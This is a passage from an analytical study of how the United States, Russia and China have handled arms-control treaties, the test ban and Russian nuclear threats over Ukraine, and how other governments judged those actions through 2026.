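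Putin's mildness probably did more than the legal argument to soften the reaction of American allies, many of whom had objected mainly because they feared a quarrel with Moscow. Ten months before the notice, the Carnegie Endowment (2001) quoted Canada's foreign minister, John Manley, as saying that if Bush could persuade the Russians and the Chinese, he could persuade Canada. It also quoted Sweden's foreign minister, Anna Lindh, who asked the United States not to pursue the project because of its consequences for disarmament. When the notice came, NATO avoided judging it, according to DW's *Mixed Reactions to U.S. ABM Pullout* (2001). France and Germany had urged Bush to keep the treaty, while Britain, Italy and Spain were more sympathetic to his plans.

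Russia was more worried about the precedent. In Brussels a few days later, its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, asked why others should abide by agreements "if one country does not abide", according to the Arms Control Association. He was blurring the difference between violating a treaty and leaving it lawfully, as the United States had done. But the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force and would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

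### The INF Treaty and the problem of a prior violation

In the INF Treaty of 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Within four years they had destroyed 2,692 of them under mutual inspection. Europeans benefited most, because the missiles had been stationed in Europe or aimed at it.

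In 2014 the United States said that Russia had broken the INF treaty by testing a prohibited cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty allowed longer-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was not meant to be based on land. In November 2018 American intelligence officials said that Russia had tested the 9M729 that way to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. They said the two sets of tests together were meant to let Russia develop a banned missile while appearing to comply. Russia replied that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed the launcher and canister. It also accused the United States of violations, chiefly by installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

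President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. He blamed Russian cheating and complained that China, which had never been a party, could freely build the missiles the treaty banned. In December, NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the finding that Russia had violated the treaty, and the United States gave Russia sixty days to return to compliance. It gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019, both governments suspended their obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

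In October 2018 Russia turned to the General Assembly again, submitting a draft resolution in support of the INF Treaty. It missed the deadline, and the disarmament committee refused to consider the draft, by 55 votes to 31 with 54 abstentions. Russia then brought a text directly to the full Assembly, which rejected it on 21 December by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions. As in its 2001 resolution on the ABM Treaty, Russia asked, in essence, that both parties keep the treaty and settle their differences by consultation. This time most of America's European allies voted against, because they thought the resolution would help Russia hide its own violation of the treaty.

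Germany badly wanted the INF Treaty to survive, and it came to blame Russia for the treaty's end even though the United States was the one that withdrew. When Trump announced his decision to withdraw, Foreign Minister Heiko Maas called it regrettable and asked Washington to consider the consequences. But he added that Germany had often urged Russia to answer the serious allegations against it and that Russia had not done so. By August 2019, he was expressing regret that Russia had failed to do what was necessary to save the treaty.

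A rival's earlier violation makes it harder for other states to blame a custodian for leaving a treaty, partly because the exit has a different effect. A state that leaves a working treaty ends the restraint on both sides, but a state that leaves after its rival has stopped complying ends only its own. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties reflects this difference by letting a party to a bilateral treaty terminate it in response to a material breach.

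Critics also have to establish who broke the treaty first. Much of the evidence on the 9M729 was secret, so a government without satellites of its own had to choose between an American assertion and a Russian denial. Most governments that depend on one of the two countries for protection will believe their protector, and the others can avoid the question by abstaining, as the largest group did in December 2018. Russia could therefore escape general condemnation by keeping the matter disputed, without proving its innocence.

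Russia's violation did not fully excuse the American withdrawal. The United States had known of the missile for years and stayed in the treaty, so it still had a choice in 2018. Its complaint about China suggests that it would have found the limits inconvenient even if Russia had complied. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile at a range the treaty had prohibited. The fairest reading is probably that Russia broke the treaty and the United States did not mind losing it. That is a charge against both custodians, but it is too complicated for a resolution, and hardly any government made it.

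### New START runs out

New START, which entered into force in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. It also provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. Spanish broadcaster RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) reports Putin's explanation that the earlier arms treaties belonged to a climate of trust that no longer existed. The Biden administration called the suspension irresponsible.

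Russia said it would still keep to New START's numerical limits. But Putin's explanation was a poor reason for stopping inspections, which are most useful when trust has gone. The treaty provided only for withdrawal, not suspension, and Russia did not accuse anyone of building prohibited missiles. This should have been the easiest exit from a bilateral treaty to attribute to one government.

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026, and the parties had already used the one extension it allowed. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said that sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally accepted. According to RTVE, it justified letting the treaty expire by saying the treaty was obsolete without China.

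Putin's offer required little of Russia. Without inspections, the United States would have had to rely on its satellites, and Russia, busy with a war, had little to gain from a race to load more warheads onto missiles. But it was still an offer of restraint, and the failure to take it up allowed Russia to present itself as the responsible party. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that at the conference, held in April and May, Russia and China expressed regret that the United States had missed its chances to negotiate a successor treaty and urged it to still consider the offer. China's representative, Sun Xiaobo, accused "a certain country" of trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others, meaning the United States, which wanted talks that included China. China made this accusation while enlarging its own arsenal faster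 than any other nuclear power.

Non-nuclear-weapon states had anticipated New START's expiry. In May 2025, at the last preparatory meeting before the NPT review conference, Austria spoke on behalf of 24 states. It asked the United States and Russia to return to full and mutual compliance, urgently begin negotiating a successor, and refrain from enlarging their deployed arsenals after the treaty ended (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025, *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*). Austria is a leading supporter of the 2017 ban treaty, yet it asked both countries to keep to a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads each. A government that rejects nuclear weapons altogether may still want the states that hold them to show restraint.

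Kimball (2026) points out in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that Washington and Moscow have no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972. They may still prevent an arms race, as President Johnson said they had a special responsibility to do, but they no longer have any specific obligation to each other to prevent one.

### What happened at Shenzhen

In September 2026, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, Trump called for arms control talks among the United States, Russia and China. The Kremlin's spokesman responded by calling talks with Washington "long overdue", according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, for the first three-way summit of their countries' leaders.

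The three leaders issued a four-point declaration. In the last point, as published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". That point does not restore New START's limits, accept the Russian offer to observe them, or mention inspections or nuclear testing. The leaders set no date for the dialogue.

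The next day, RTVE reports, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the summit a possible starting point but saw no basis for expecting negotiations soon, or even for discussing their format. He also wanted any talks to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies, which would make an agreement slower to reach. Kang notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still expects the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 warheads each, to make substantial cuts before it accepts limits on its 600 or so. But Xi did propose regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three to communicate in a crisis.

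An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, makes the case for the meeting. In February the limits had lapsed and the three powers had never met as a group. By November they had agreed to talk about nuclear risks, with China taking part, which had been the American condition for any new agreement. This is a fair point about diplomacy, but "brake" is too strong, since the declaration doesn't require any government to build fewer warheads.

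The leaders made a more ambitious claim to stewardship at the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons, and Putin as saying that they held "joint responsibility for maintaining international peace". The newspaper also reported fears among smaller countries that the three leaders wanted to divide the world into spheres of influence. The declaration gave some grounds for these fears. In it, the leaders mentioned nuclear proliferation, which other states have promised to avoid, but not disarmament, which their own countries have promised to pursue. They also agreed that the International Criminal Court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Putin, must not abuse its jurisdiction. Xi separately called for the complete prohibition and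 destruction of nuclear weapons, as he had before, but the three leaders did not include this in the joint text.

### The test ban

States that join the CTBT promise not to carry out nuclear explosions of any size. The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 listed states with nuclear technology ratify it, and some have not. Its monitoring network already operates, though, and every nuclear power except North Korea has observed its own testing moratorium since the 1990s. Tests have become rare as a result. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* reports more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades.

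The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. China signed but never ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 and for more than twenty years had a better record on the treaty than the United States. In November 2023, Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification. The Russian government said it was putting itself in the same position as the United States, and that it would remain a signatory and would not test unless the Americans did.

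Russia gave up no restraint that had practical effect when it withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty, and its excuse, that the United States had never ratified, was true. But a state that claims to be a more responsible custodian than its rival cannot very well defend withdrawing its ratification by pointing out that the rival never ratified. The European Union and Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, criticised the decision, but Washington's own failure to ratify complicated their criticism.

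Two years later the American position changed as well. On 30 October 2025, minutes before meeting Xi in South Korea, Trump wrote that because of other countries' testing programmes he had told the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". Gulf News' *Trump hails lowered 10% tariff, rare earth deal with Xi* noted that he might have meant nuclear explosions, which the United States last carried out in 1992, or flights of missiles and other systems that can carry warheads. The day before, Putin had announced a successful test of a nuclear-powered underwater drone, which did not involve a nuclear explosion. The American energy secretary soon said the planned American tests would not involve one either. Trump nevertheless accused Russia and China of secret testing, which both deny, and Putin told his officials to prepare proposals for a possible Russian test.

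At the 2026 review conference the United States made its accusation specific, alleging that China had conducted a prohibited test in 2020. The American case for testing "on an equal basis" depends on such charges. If China or Russia has been secretly carrying out very small explosions, an American test would look like the INF withdrawal, a response to another country's breach. Other governments would again have to judge a claim they have trouble checking, because the smallest explosions are the hardest to detect. At the end of the conference, Britain, France and the United States proposed measures to make tests of any size easier to detect.

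While the dispute was still unsettled, the American delegation tried to remove the language supporting the test ban from the conference's draft final document. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the vast majority of states defeated the attempt. The draft still said that nuclear-weapon states needed to ratify the treaty and keep their testing moratoriums. But the majority gained no commitment, because the United States and Iran could not agree on a passage about Iran's nuclear programme and the conference never adopted the document.

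By the time of the annual UN meeting against nuclear tests, a few months later, no nuclear power had openly resumed explosive testing. Tonga had just ratified the CTBT, bringing the number of parties to 179. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect were still not among them, including the United States, Russia and China. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the General Assembly that even contemplating a return to testing was dangerous, because one test could set off others. The leaders at Shenzhen did not reaffirm their moratoriums, though they would have given up almost nothing by doing so.

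### Which exits drew the strongest reaction

Of the completed exits, the ABM withdrawal met the most opposition. Russia sponsored similar resolutions in the UN General Assembly on the ABM and INF treaties. The Assembly adopted the first by 82 votes to 5 in 2001 and rejected the second by 46 to 43 in 2018. The obvious difference is that nobody seriously accused Russia of breaking the ABM Treaty, whereas NATO's members had concluded that it was breaking the INF Treaty. It is unclear how much this affected the results, because Russia had also seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and by 2018 many European governments would have hesitated to support any Russian text on security. Both votes took place before the United States left the treaties, so they show what governments wanted it to do, not how they judged the withdrawals afterwards.

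The 82-state majority in the ABM vote also exaggerates how much standing the United States lost. Its allies, whose opinion mattered most to it, abstained. Some of the 82 states were voting for strategic stability and others against American power, and China and Russia had their own arsenals to protect from American defences. The damage is clearer in the later NPT meetings, where the New Agenda Coalition could quote a promise that Washington had helped to write and then disowned.

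The slow lapse of New START drew less protest than the treaty's importance would suggest. Only 24 of the NPT's 191 parties joined Austria's statement in 2025, which addressed the United States and Russia alike. At the same meeting, 48 states joined a statement condemning Russia for its war against Ukraine and its nuclear rhetoric. Governments seem to have found it easier to unite against a threat from one state than against two states' neglect of a treaty, although many of the 48 were European countries with particular reasons to fear Russia.

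The threat to resume testing has produced the broadest resistance, even though nobody has yet carried it out. This is probably because so many countries have a direct stake in the test ban. Non-nuclear-weapon states have signed and ratified it, many host its monitoring stations, and people in Kazakhstan and the Pacific lived with the fallout of other countries' tests. In 2001 an American delegate could tell the General Assembly that the ABM Treaty was a matter for its parties, but the parties to the test ban are most of the world.

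## Russian nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine

Since February 2022, Russia has used its nuclear arsenal to discourage other countries from helping Ukraine resist its invasion. This goes further than leaving a treaty, which may make other states less safe but does not threaten them. Nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in the war, so the evidence of these threats consists of Russia's speeches, military orders, published policy and choice of missiles.

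Some of these acts were more explicit threats than others. In a few speeches, President Putin threatened a terrible response if other countries took actions he described. More often, he sent a signal, such as an alert order or a deployment, and left others to guess what it meant. He also rewrote Russia's doctrine, the published policy on when it would use nuclear weapons.

### The warning and the alert order of February 2022

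When Putin announced the invasion on television before dawn on 24 February 2022, he warned other countries that anyone who tried to interfere would face "such consequences that you have never experienced in your history" (translation from CNN, *Russia attacks Ukraine*, 2022). He did not mention nuclear weapons, but his audience included countries that had lived through two world wars, and it is hard to think of anything else that would have been worse than those wars.

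On 27 February 2022, Putin ordered Russia's deterrence forces, which include its nuclear forces, onto a "special regime of combat duty". He cited "unfriendly economic actions" by Western countries and "aggressive statements" by leaders of NATO countries (Bugos, 2022, *Putin Orders Russian Nuclear Weapons on Higher Alert*), neither of which was an attack on Russia.

A senior American defence official saw no reason to doubt that Putin had given the order, but said its practical meaning was unclear. The next day Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu reported that the nuclear forces had begun combat duty with extra staff, according to Xinhua's *Russia's nuclear triad put on high alert* (2022). Adding staff is a modest step compared with moving warheads or sending more submarines to sea, and the United States did not raise its own alert level. When journalists asked Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya,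 whether Russia might use nuclear weapons, he said "god forbid" and called Moscow's actions "a kind of deterrence".

### Putin's speech of September 2022

By September 2022 Ukraine was winning back territory. On the 21st Putin called up 300,000 reservists and made his most explicit threat of the war. In the English version quoted in JURIST's *Putin escalates Ukraine rhetoric with mobilization executive order, nuclear threats, annexation hints* (2022), he said Russia would "certainly make use of all weapon systems available to us" if anyone threatened "the territorial integrity of our country", and added that this was "not a bluff".

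Even here Putin did not say that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and he presented the threat as a reply. In the fuller text that the Russian news site Mediazona (2022) published, he first accused the West of "nuclear blackmail" and claimed that representatives of NATO countries had talked about using nuclear weapons against Russia. He named nobody, but he may have been thinking of Liz Truss, who said in August, while campaigning to become British prime minister, that she was ready to order a nuclear launch if she had to. She was answering a general question about the job and had not threatened Russia.

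Nine days after the speech, Putin signed decrees annexing the Ukrainian regions of Kherson, Zaporizhzhia, Luhansk and Donetsk, although Ukrainian troops still held parts of them. His words about territorial integrity now seemed to cover these regions, so Ukraine would risk a nuclear response if it tried to recover its own towns. Ukraine tried anyway, and its army entered the city of Kherson on 11 November, six weeks after the annexation. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon.

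Observers disagreed about how new Putin's threat was. Giacomo and Bugos (2022), in *Putin Calls Up Reservists, Renews Nuclear Threat*, report that Andrey Baklitskiy of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research thought it went beyond Russian doctrine. The doctrine then allowed nuclear use in a conventional war only if the state's very existence was under threat, and Putin had added territorial integrity and a vague promise to protect people, independence and freedom. A senior White House official thought the language was much like Putin's earlier statements and saw no sign that Russia was about to use the weapons. These views are compatible because Putin could widen the stated conditions for nuclear use without moving any warheads.

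### Belarus, the new doctrine and the Oreshnik

On the day of the alert order, Belarus held a referendum that dropped its constitutional commitment to be free of nuclear weapons, and it renewed an offer to host Russian ones. On 25 March 2023 Putin said that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for use in a regional war) in Belarus. In June he said the first warheads had arrived. Russia could already hit most of the same targets from its own territory, so the deployment was probably more useful as a signal than as a military measure.

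Putin pointed out, correctly, that the United States had long kept nuclear bombs in allied countries in Europe. But his plan contradicted a joint statement that he and Xi Jinping had signed four days before he announced it, which called on all nuclear powers to keep their weapons on their own territory.

On 19 November 2024 Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine. It allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that poses a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, whereas the old doctrine had required a threat to the existence of the state. The change made official much of what Baklitskiy had noticed in the speech two years earlier. The new doctrine also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear power takes part in it or supports it. Putin had previewed the changes in September, while Western governments were debating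 whether to let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles deep into Russia. He signed them two days after reports that Washington had agreed.

The Cipher Brief wrote that Russia's revised nuclear doctrine "appeared to lower" the threshold for nuclear use. The cautious wording is sensible, because nobody outside the Kremlin knows what Putin would regard as a critical threat, and a doctrine does not oblige him to act on it. Publishing a doctrine can be responsible, since non-nuclear-weapon states often ask the nuclear powers to be more open about their policies, but the timing of this one made it a warning to Washington as well.

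Two days later Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik is a ground-launched ballistic missile of a class that the INF Treaty banned until 2019, and it can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. The one fired at Dnipro was not nuclear-armed. According to the Kremlin, Russia notified the United States about half an hour before the launch, which reduced the risk of anyone mistaking it for a nuclear attack. Russia fired a second Oreshnik at western Ukraine, near the Polish border, in January 2026. It fired a third at Bila Tserkva, near Kyiv, in May, according to Financial Express' *Russia uses nuclear-capable Oreshnik in one of the war's biggest attacks*. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*, reported in September that a member of the Russian parliament's defence committee had threatened a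 fourth launch in revenge for a naval drone strike on Sochi.

Whether these launches were nuclear signals is debatable. Russia has fired other nuclear-capable missiles, such as the Iskander, throughout the war, and governments have not usually treated each launch as a nuclear signal. But the Oreshnik is rarer, and it releases several warheads, a design that states have mainly used for nuclear weapons. Putin has also encouraged the comparison by claiming that several Oreshniks could do as much damage as a nuclear attack even with conventional warheads, and he has warned that Russia could fire them at Ukraine's Western allies (Ward, 2026, *Russia unleashes nuclear-capable Oreshnik ballistic missile in deadly overnight strike on Ukraine*).

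Russia said the January launch was retaliation for a Ukrainian drone attack on one of Putin's residences. *Russia strikes western Ukraine with Oreshnik ballistic missile* (Gak, Tarasova-Markina et al., 2026) reports that the CIA had concluded Ukraine was not targeting any such residence. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany called the launch "escalatory and unacceptable" and said Russia's justification was fabricated.

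### What Putin was trying to achieve

Researchers from the German institute SWP and the Peace Research Center Prague coded more than 400 nuclear-related statements and actions by Russia, Belarus and Western governments between autumn 2021 and January 2025. According to the Prague center's summary of the results, *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025), most Russian signals were meant to make the war seem likely to get out of control, rather than to threaten explicitly. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, sent such a signal when he warned of "full-scale nuclear war" with NATO. A speaker who gives this kind of warning can easily deny having made a threat by saying he was only describing a danger.

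Analysts mostly agree that Russia wanted to keep NATO out of the war. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, adds that Russia probably hoped to limit Western aid to Ukraine and divide the alliance. Keeping NATO out is easier to defend than the other aims, because most governments would welcome preventing a direct war between Russia and NATO, and every nuclear power claims to deter attacks on itself. But Russia had no right to stop other states from helping Ukraine defend itself.

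Sources disagree about whether Putin would have carried out his threats. In October 2022, President Biden said that Putin was "not joking" about the possible use of tactical nuclear weapons and spoke of "the prospect of Armageddon", according to *Deter and Divide* (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, 2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS's *Deterring Nuclear Weapons Use in Ukraine* says that Putin wants the West to think he would use nuclear weapons, but that this does not necessarily mean he would. CSIS's *The Long Shadow* found that Russian officials increased their threats after battlefield setbacks and at times responded to outside pressure. This suggests that they were managing the threats deliberately, though it cannot show what Putin would have done if his army had collapsed.

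Russia's nuclear rhetoric was difficult to predict even a few weeks ahead. On 5 September 2022 the former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans observed, in Evans (2022), *International Norms after Ukraine*, that Russian nuclear talk had recently become less strident. Sixteen days later Putin said that he was not bluffing. Evans was more worried about the longer-term effect of Putin talking about nuclear weapons as though an army could use them in battle. That worry applies even if Putin was bluffing, because other leaders can still learn from a bluff that nuclear threats are useful, and a government that bluffs with nuclear weapons is still using them to coerce.

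### Why the threats damage a stewardship claim

On 3 January 2022, seven weeks before the invasion, the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had said the same in 1985, but *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* (2022) noted that the five states had never affirmed it together.

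Russia can say it has kept to that sentence, since it has not fought a nuclear war. It can also argue that its warnings helped prevent one by keeping NATO's armies out of Ukraine. The five leaders did not promise never to make nuclear threats, but they did say that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". In Ukraine, Russia was the aggressor, and it used nuclear threats to deter other states from stopping it.

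Russia had also made promises to Ukraine itself. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its strategic warheads remained in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. In the Budapest Memorandum, signed on 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's existing borders and not to threaten or use force against its territory or independence. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear-weapon state.

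In 2016 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov claimed that Russia's only obligation under the Budapest Memorandum was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. He was wrong, because Russia also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia has a stronger argument in the memorandum's exception for attacks made in association with a nuclear-weapon state, which the joint-attack clause in its 2024 nuclear doctrine closely resembles. But Ukraine is defending itself when it fires American missiles at Russian forces, so applying the exception would let Russia benefit from having started the war.

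People sometimes exaggerate what Ukraine gave up. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time, money and technical work to turn the warheads into an arsenal it could use. The memorandum also provided little protection, because its signatories promised only to seek help from the UN Security Council if someone threatened Ukraine with nuclear aggression, and Russia has a veto there. Still, Ukraine gave up weapons that might have become a deterrent and received assurances from a state that later invaded it.

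The threats damage a stewardship claim more than withdrawal from a treaty between two nuclear powers does, because Russia, one of the five nuclear-weapon states, used its privilege under the NPT to threaten Ukraine, which had kept its side of the bargain. Other non-nuclear-weapon states could imagine themselves in Ukraine's position, and some have since sought more nuclear protection.

It was also easy to see that Russia was responsible for the threats. When the INF Treaty collapsed, governments had to judge secret evidence about a missile, but anyone could watch Putin make these threats in his speeches. NATO's expansion may help explain why he felt threatened, but no NATO army had attacked Russia. It was not yet clear whether other governments would treat the threats as Russia's own failing or as something nuclear powers do.

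### Condemning Russia or condemning every threat

On 2 March 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. The resolution's preamble also condemned Russia's decision to increase the readiness of its nuclear forces. Brazil voted in favour, while China, India and South Africa abstained. Most of the resolution concerned the invasion, so the vote is only weak evidence of what those governments thought about the nuclear alert.

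The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), the 2017 ban treaty, held their first meeting in Vienna in June. According to Arms Control Association's *The First TPNW Meeting and the Future of the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, the treaty had 66 parties by then, and another 34 countries attended as observers. In the Vienna Declaration, which PIR Center (2022) reproduces, the parties said they were "alarmed and dismayed" by nuclear threats and by "increasingly strident nuclear rhetoric". They condemned every nuclear threat, "explicit or implicit", whatever the reason for making it. Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* calls the declaration the strongest multilateral criticism of such threats. It was the broadest such criticism, but it did not name Russia.

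That omission resulted from a disagreement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that many delegations condemned Russian aggression in their own statements, but others did not. Several parties to the ban treaty, including Cuba, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Vietnam, had abstained in the General Assembly in March, so all of them would have found it difficult to accept a text that named Russia.

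There was also a reasonable argument for not naming Russia. The parties believe that every nuclear power threatens others by keeping the weapons ready for use, and singling out one might have implied that the rest were behaving acceptably. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban States Solidify 2017 Treaty* reports that the declaration said nuclear weapons serve "to coerce and intimidate" and "to facilitate aggression", and concluded that deterrence doctrines are a fallacy. Anyone who had followed the war would have recognised Russia in the description. But a state can object to all nuclear threats and still name the government that has just made one, so the argument was also convenient for governments that did not want to offend Moscow.

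In November the leaders of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, met in Bali. Their declaration recorded that "most members strongly condemned the war in Ukraine" and that there were "other views". The sentence on nuclear weapons had no such qualification: "The use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible." Russia, a G20 member, accepted the text. Because the sentence named no country, Russia could not easily reject it, and could accept it without admitting that it had broken the rule. The G20 repeated the sentence in New Delhi a year later.

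Four of the G20's members show how differently governments could arrive at that wording:

- China criticised nuclear threats without saying who had made them. Twelve days before the Bali declaration, Xi told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that the world should oppose both the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. A Chinese position paper on the war repeated the point in February 2023. China needs Russia as a partner against American pressure, but it has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and threats like Putin's are hard to square with that policy.
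- India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told Shoigu in October 2022 that neither side should resort to the nuclear option, although Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. India bought most of its arms from Russia and, after the invasion, a great deal of its oil. It also relies on nuclear deterrence itself, so it had no wish to join the ban treaty's condemnation of all threats.
- Brazil was the readiest of the four to blame Russia for the invasion. It had signed the ban treaty but not ratified it. In 2024 it issued a joint peace proposal with China that opposed the use of nuclear weapons and did not mention threats.
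- South Africa is a party to the ban treaty and the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. It supported the Vienna Declaration but avoided blaming Russia for the war. Its governing party remembers Soviet support against apartheid, and it values its ties to Moscow through the BRICS group.

Tian Shichen, who heads a Chinese think tank, also avoids singling out Russia in Tian (2026), *Nuclear Shadows*. He writes that the United States and Russia have the heaviest duties because they have the largest arsenals, and warns that strategic stability will not last if its "principal custodians" seem ambivalent about its norms. He mentions the war in Ukraine only as a place where nuclear rhetoric has become normal, without saying whose. He is more specific about the United States, which he accuses of using a perceived Iranian nuclear danger to justify military action.

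At the May 2025 NPT meeting, 48 states, including European governments, condemned Russia's nuclear rhetoric and its announced deployment in Belarus. Kuramitsu and colleagues report that the United States did not join them, in line with its other abstentions on the war since Trump returned to office. The United States had signed the Budapest Memorandum, and its silence made it easier for other governments to think that the condemnation depended on politics as much as on principle.

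### Whether deterrence by NATO is also a threat

NATO's members rely on American, British and French nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Deterrence works only if adversaries believe the weapons would be used, and in that sense it always contains a threat. The parties to the nuclear ban treaty had this in mind when they condemned both implicit and explicit threats in the Vienna Declaration. The Arms Control Association's *A Turning Point on Nuclear Deterrence* welcomed the declaration as a more forceful answer than the idea that some states' nuclear threats are more responsible than others.

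NATO answered this criticism on 21 April 2026, six days before the NPT review conference opened in New York. In the *North Atlantic Council statement on the occasion of the 11th review conference* (2026), NATO's 32 members accused Russia of "irresponsibly threatening nuclear rhetoric" and said they would "reject any attempt to delegitimise nuclear deterrence". They said their own nuclear weapons were meant to preserve peace, prevent coercion and deter aggression. The Council decides by consensus, so this time the United States joined the criticism of Russia.

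On the same day Boris Ruge, a NATO assistant secretary general, told Reuters, "We don't brandish our nuclear weapons." He called the Oreshnik launches another example of Russia's irresponsible nuclear signalling, according to The Straits Times' *NATO criticises Russian and Chinese nuclear stances, urges cooperation with US*. The data from Prague mostly support him for the first three years of the war. Western governments focused on deterring Russian nuclear use and calming the situation, and largely avoided explicit nuclear threats. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, did warn Russia in September 2022 of "catastrophic consequences", but only if it used nuclear weapons, and American planners were mainly considering conventional strikes and sanctions.

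Ruge's claim is less convincing for the period after the data end. In August 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines into "the appropriate regions" in response to remarks by Medvedev. He did not say whether they carried nuclear weapons, and he may not have moved any submarines. Putin's alert order had been similarly vague. Unlike Putin, Trump was not trying to shield an invasion, but he was still brandishing military force in response to an insult.

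In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice held that threatening force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful, but it declined to rule on the policy of deterrence as such. By this test, Russia's threats were unlawful at least where they supported a war of conquest. States may lawfully respond to an attack, as NATO promises to do, though a nuclear response would probably violate the law of armed conflict in most cases. The Vienna Declaration goes further than the Court, stating that any threat to use nuclear weapons violates international law.

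It therefore matters whom a threat protects and what demand comes with it. NATO uses deterrence to demand that Russia leave its members alone, while Putin demanded that other countries let him take territory from a neighbour. This distinction will not satisfy people who reject all nuclear deterrence, but it is a strong reply to anyone who says that Russia merely did openly what NATO does quietly.

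NATO's criticism of Russia over Belarus is weaker. In its speech to the review conference on 30 April, NATO (2026) defended the American bombs in Europe by saying that such arrangements predated the NPT and were well known when states negotiated it. That may show that the arrangements are lawful, but it does not explain why stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's territory is responsible when the United States does it and intimidating when Russia does. A better argument would be that Russia acted during an invasion it had launched partly from Belarus. In the same speech, NATO called itself a "responsible actor" and offered its partnerships with about 40 other NPT parties as proof, but a country can train with NATO's armies without accepting that NATO members should have nuclear weapons.

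Russia also claims to be a responsible nuclear power, and in February 2026, as New START expired, it said it would remain one. That promise concerned how it would behave without limits on its arsenal and did not address its nuclear threats against Ukraine's supporters. Yet Russia had accepted the G20's Bali declaration, which called such threats inadmissible.

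## Modernising and enlarging the arsenals

All five nuclear-weapon states are building new nuclear weapons, although Russia's threats during the war in Ukraine set it apart from the other four. They call this modernisation, a word that covers everything from replacing a worn-out submarine to producing more warheads. Some of these programmes are much easier to justify than others.

The estimates below come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. Usable warheads are those on missiles, at bomber bases or in military stores. Retired warheads are waiting for dismantlement.

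| State | Usable, January 2025 | Usable, January 2026 | Retired, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,020 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,342 |
| China | 600 | 620 | few or none |
| France | 290 | 290 | 80 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 | few or none |

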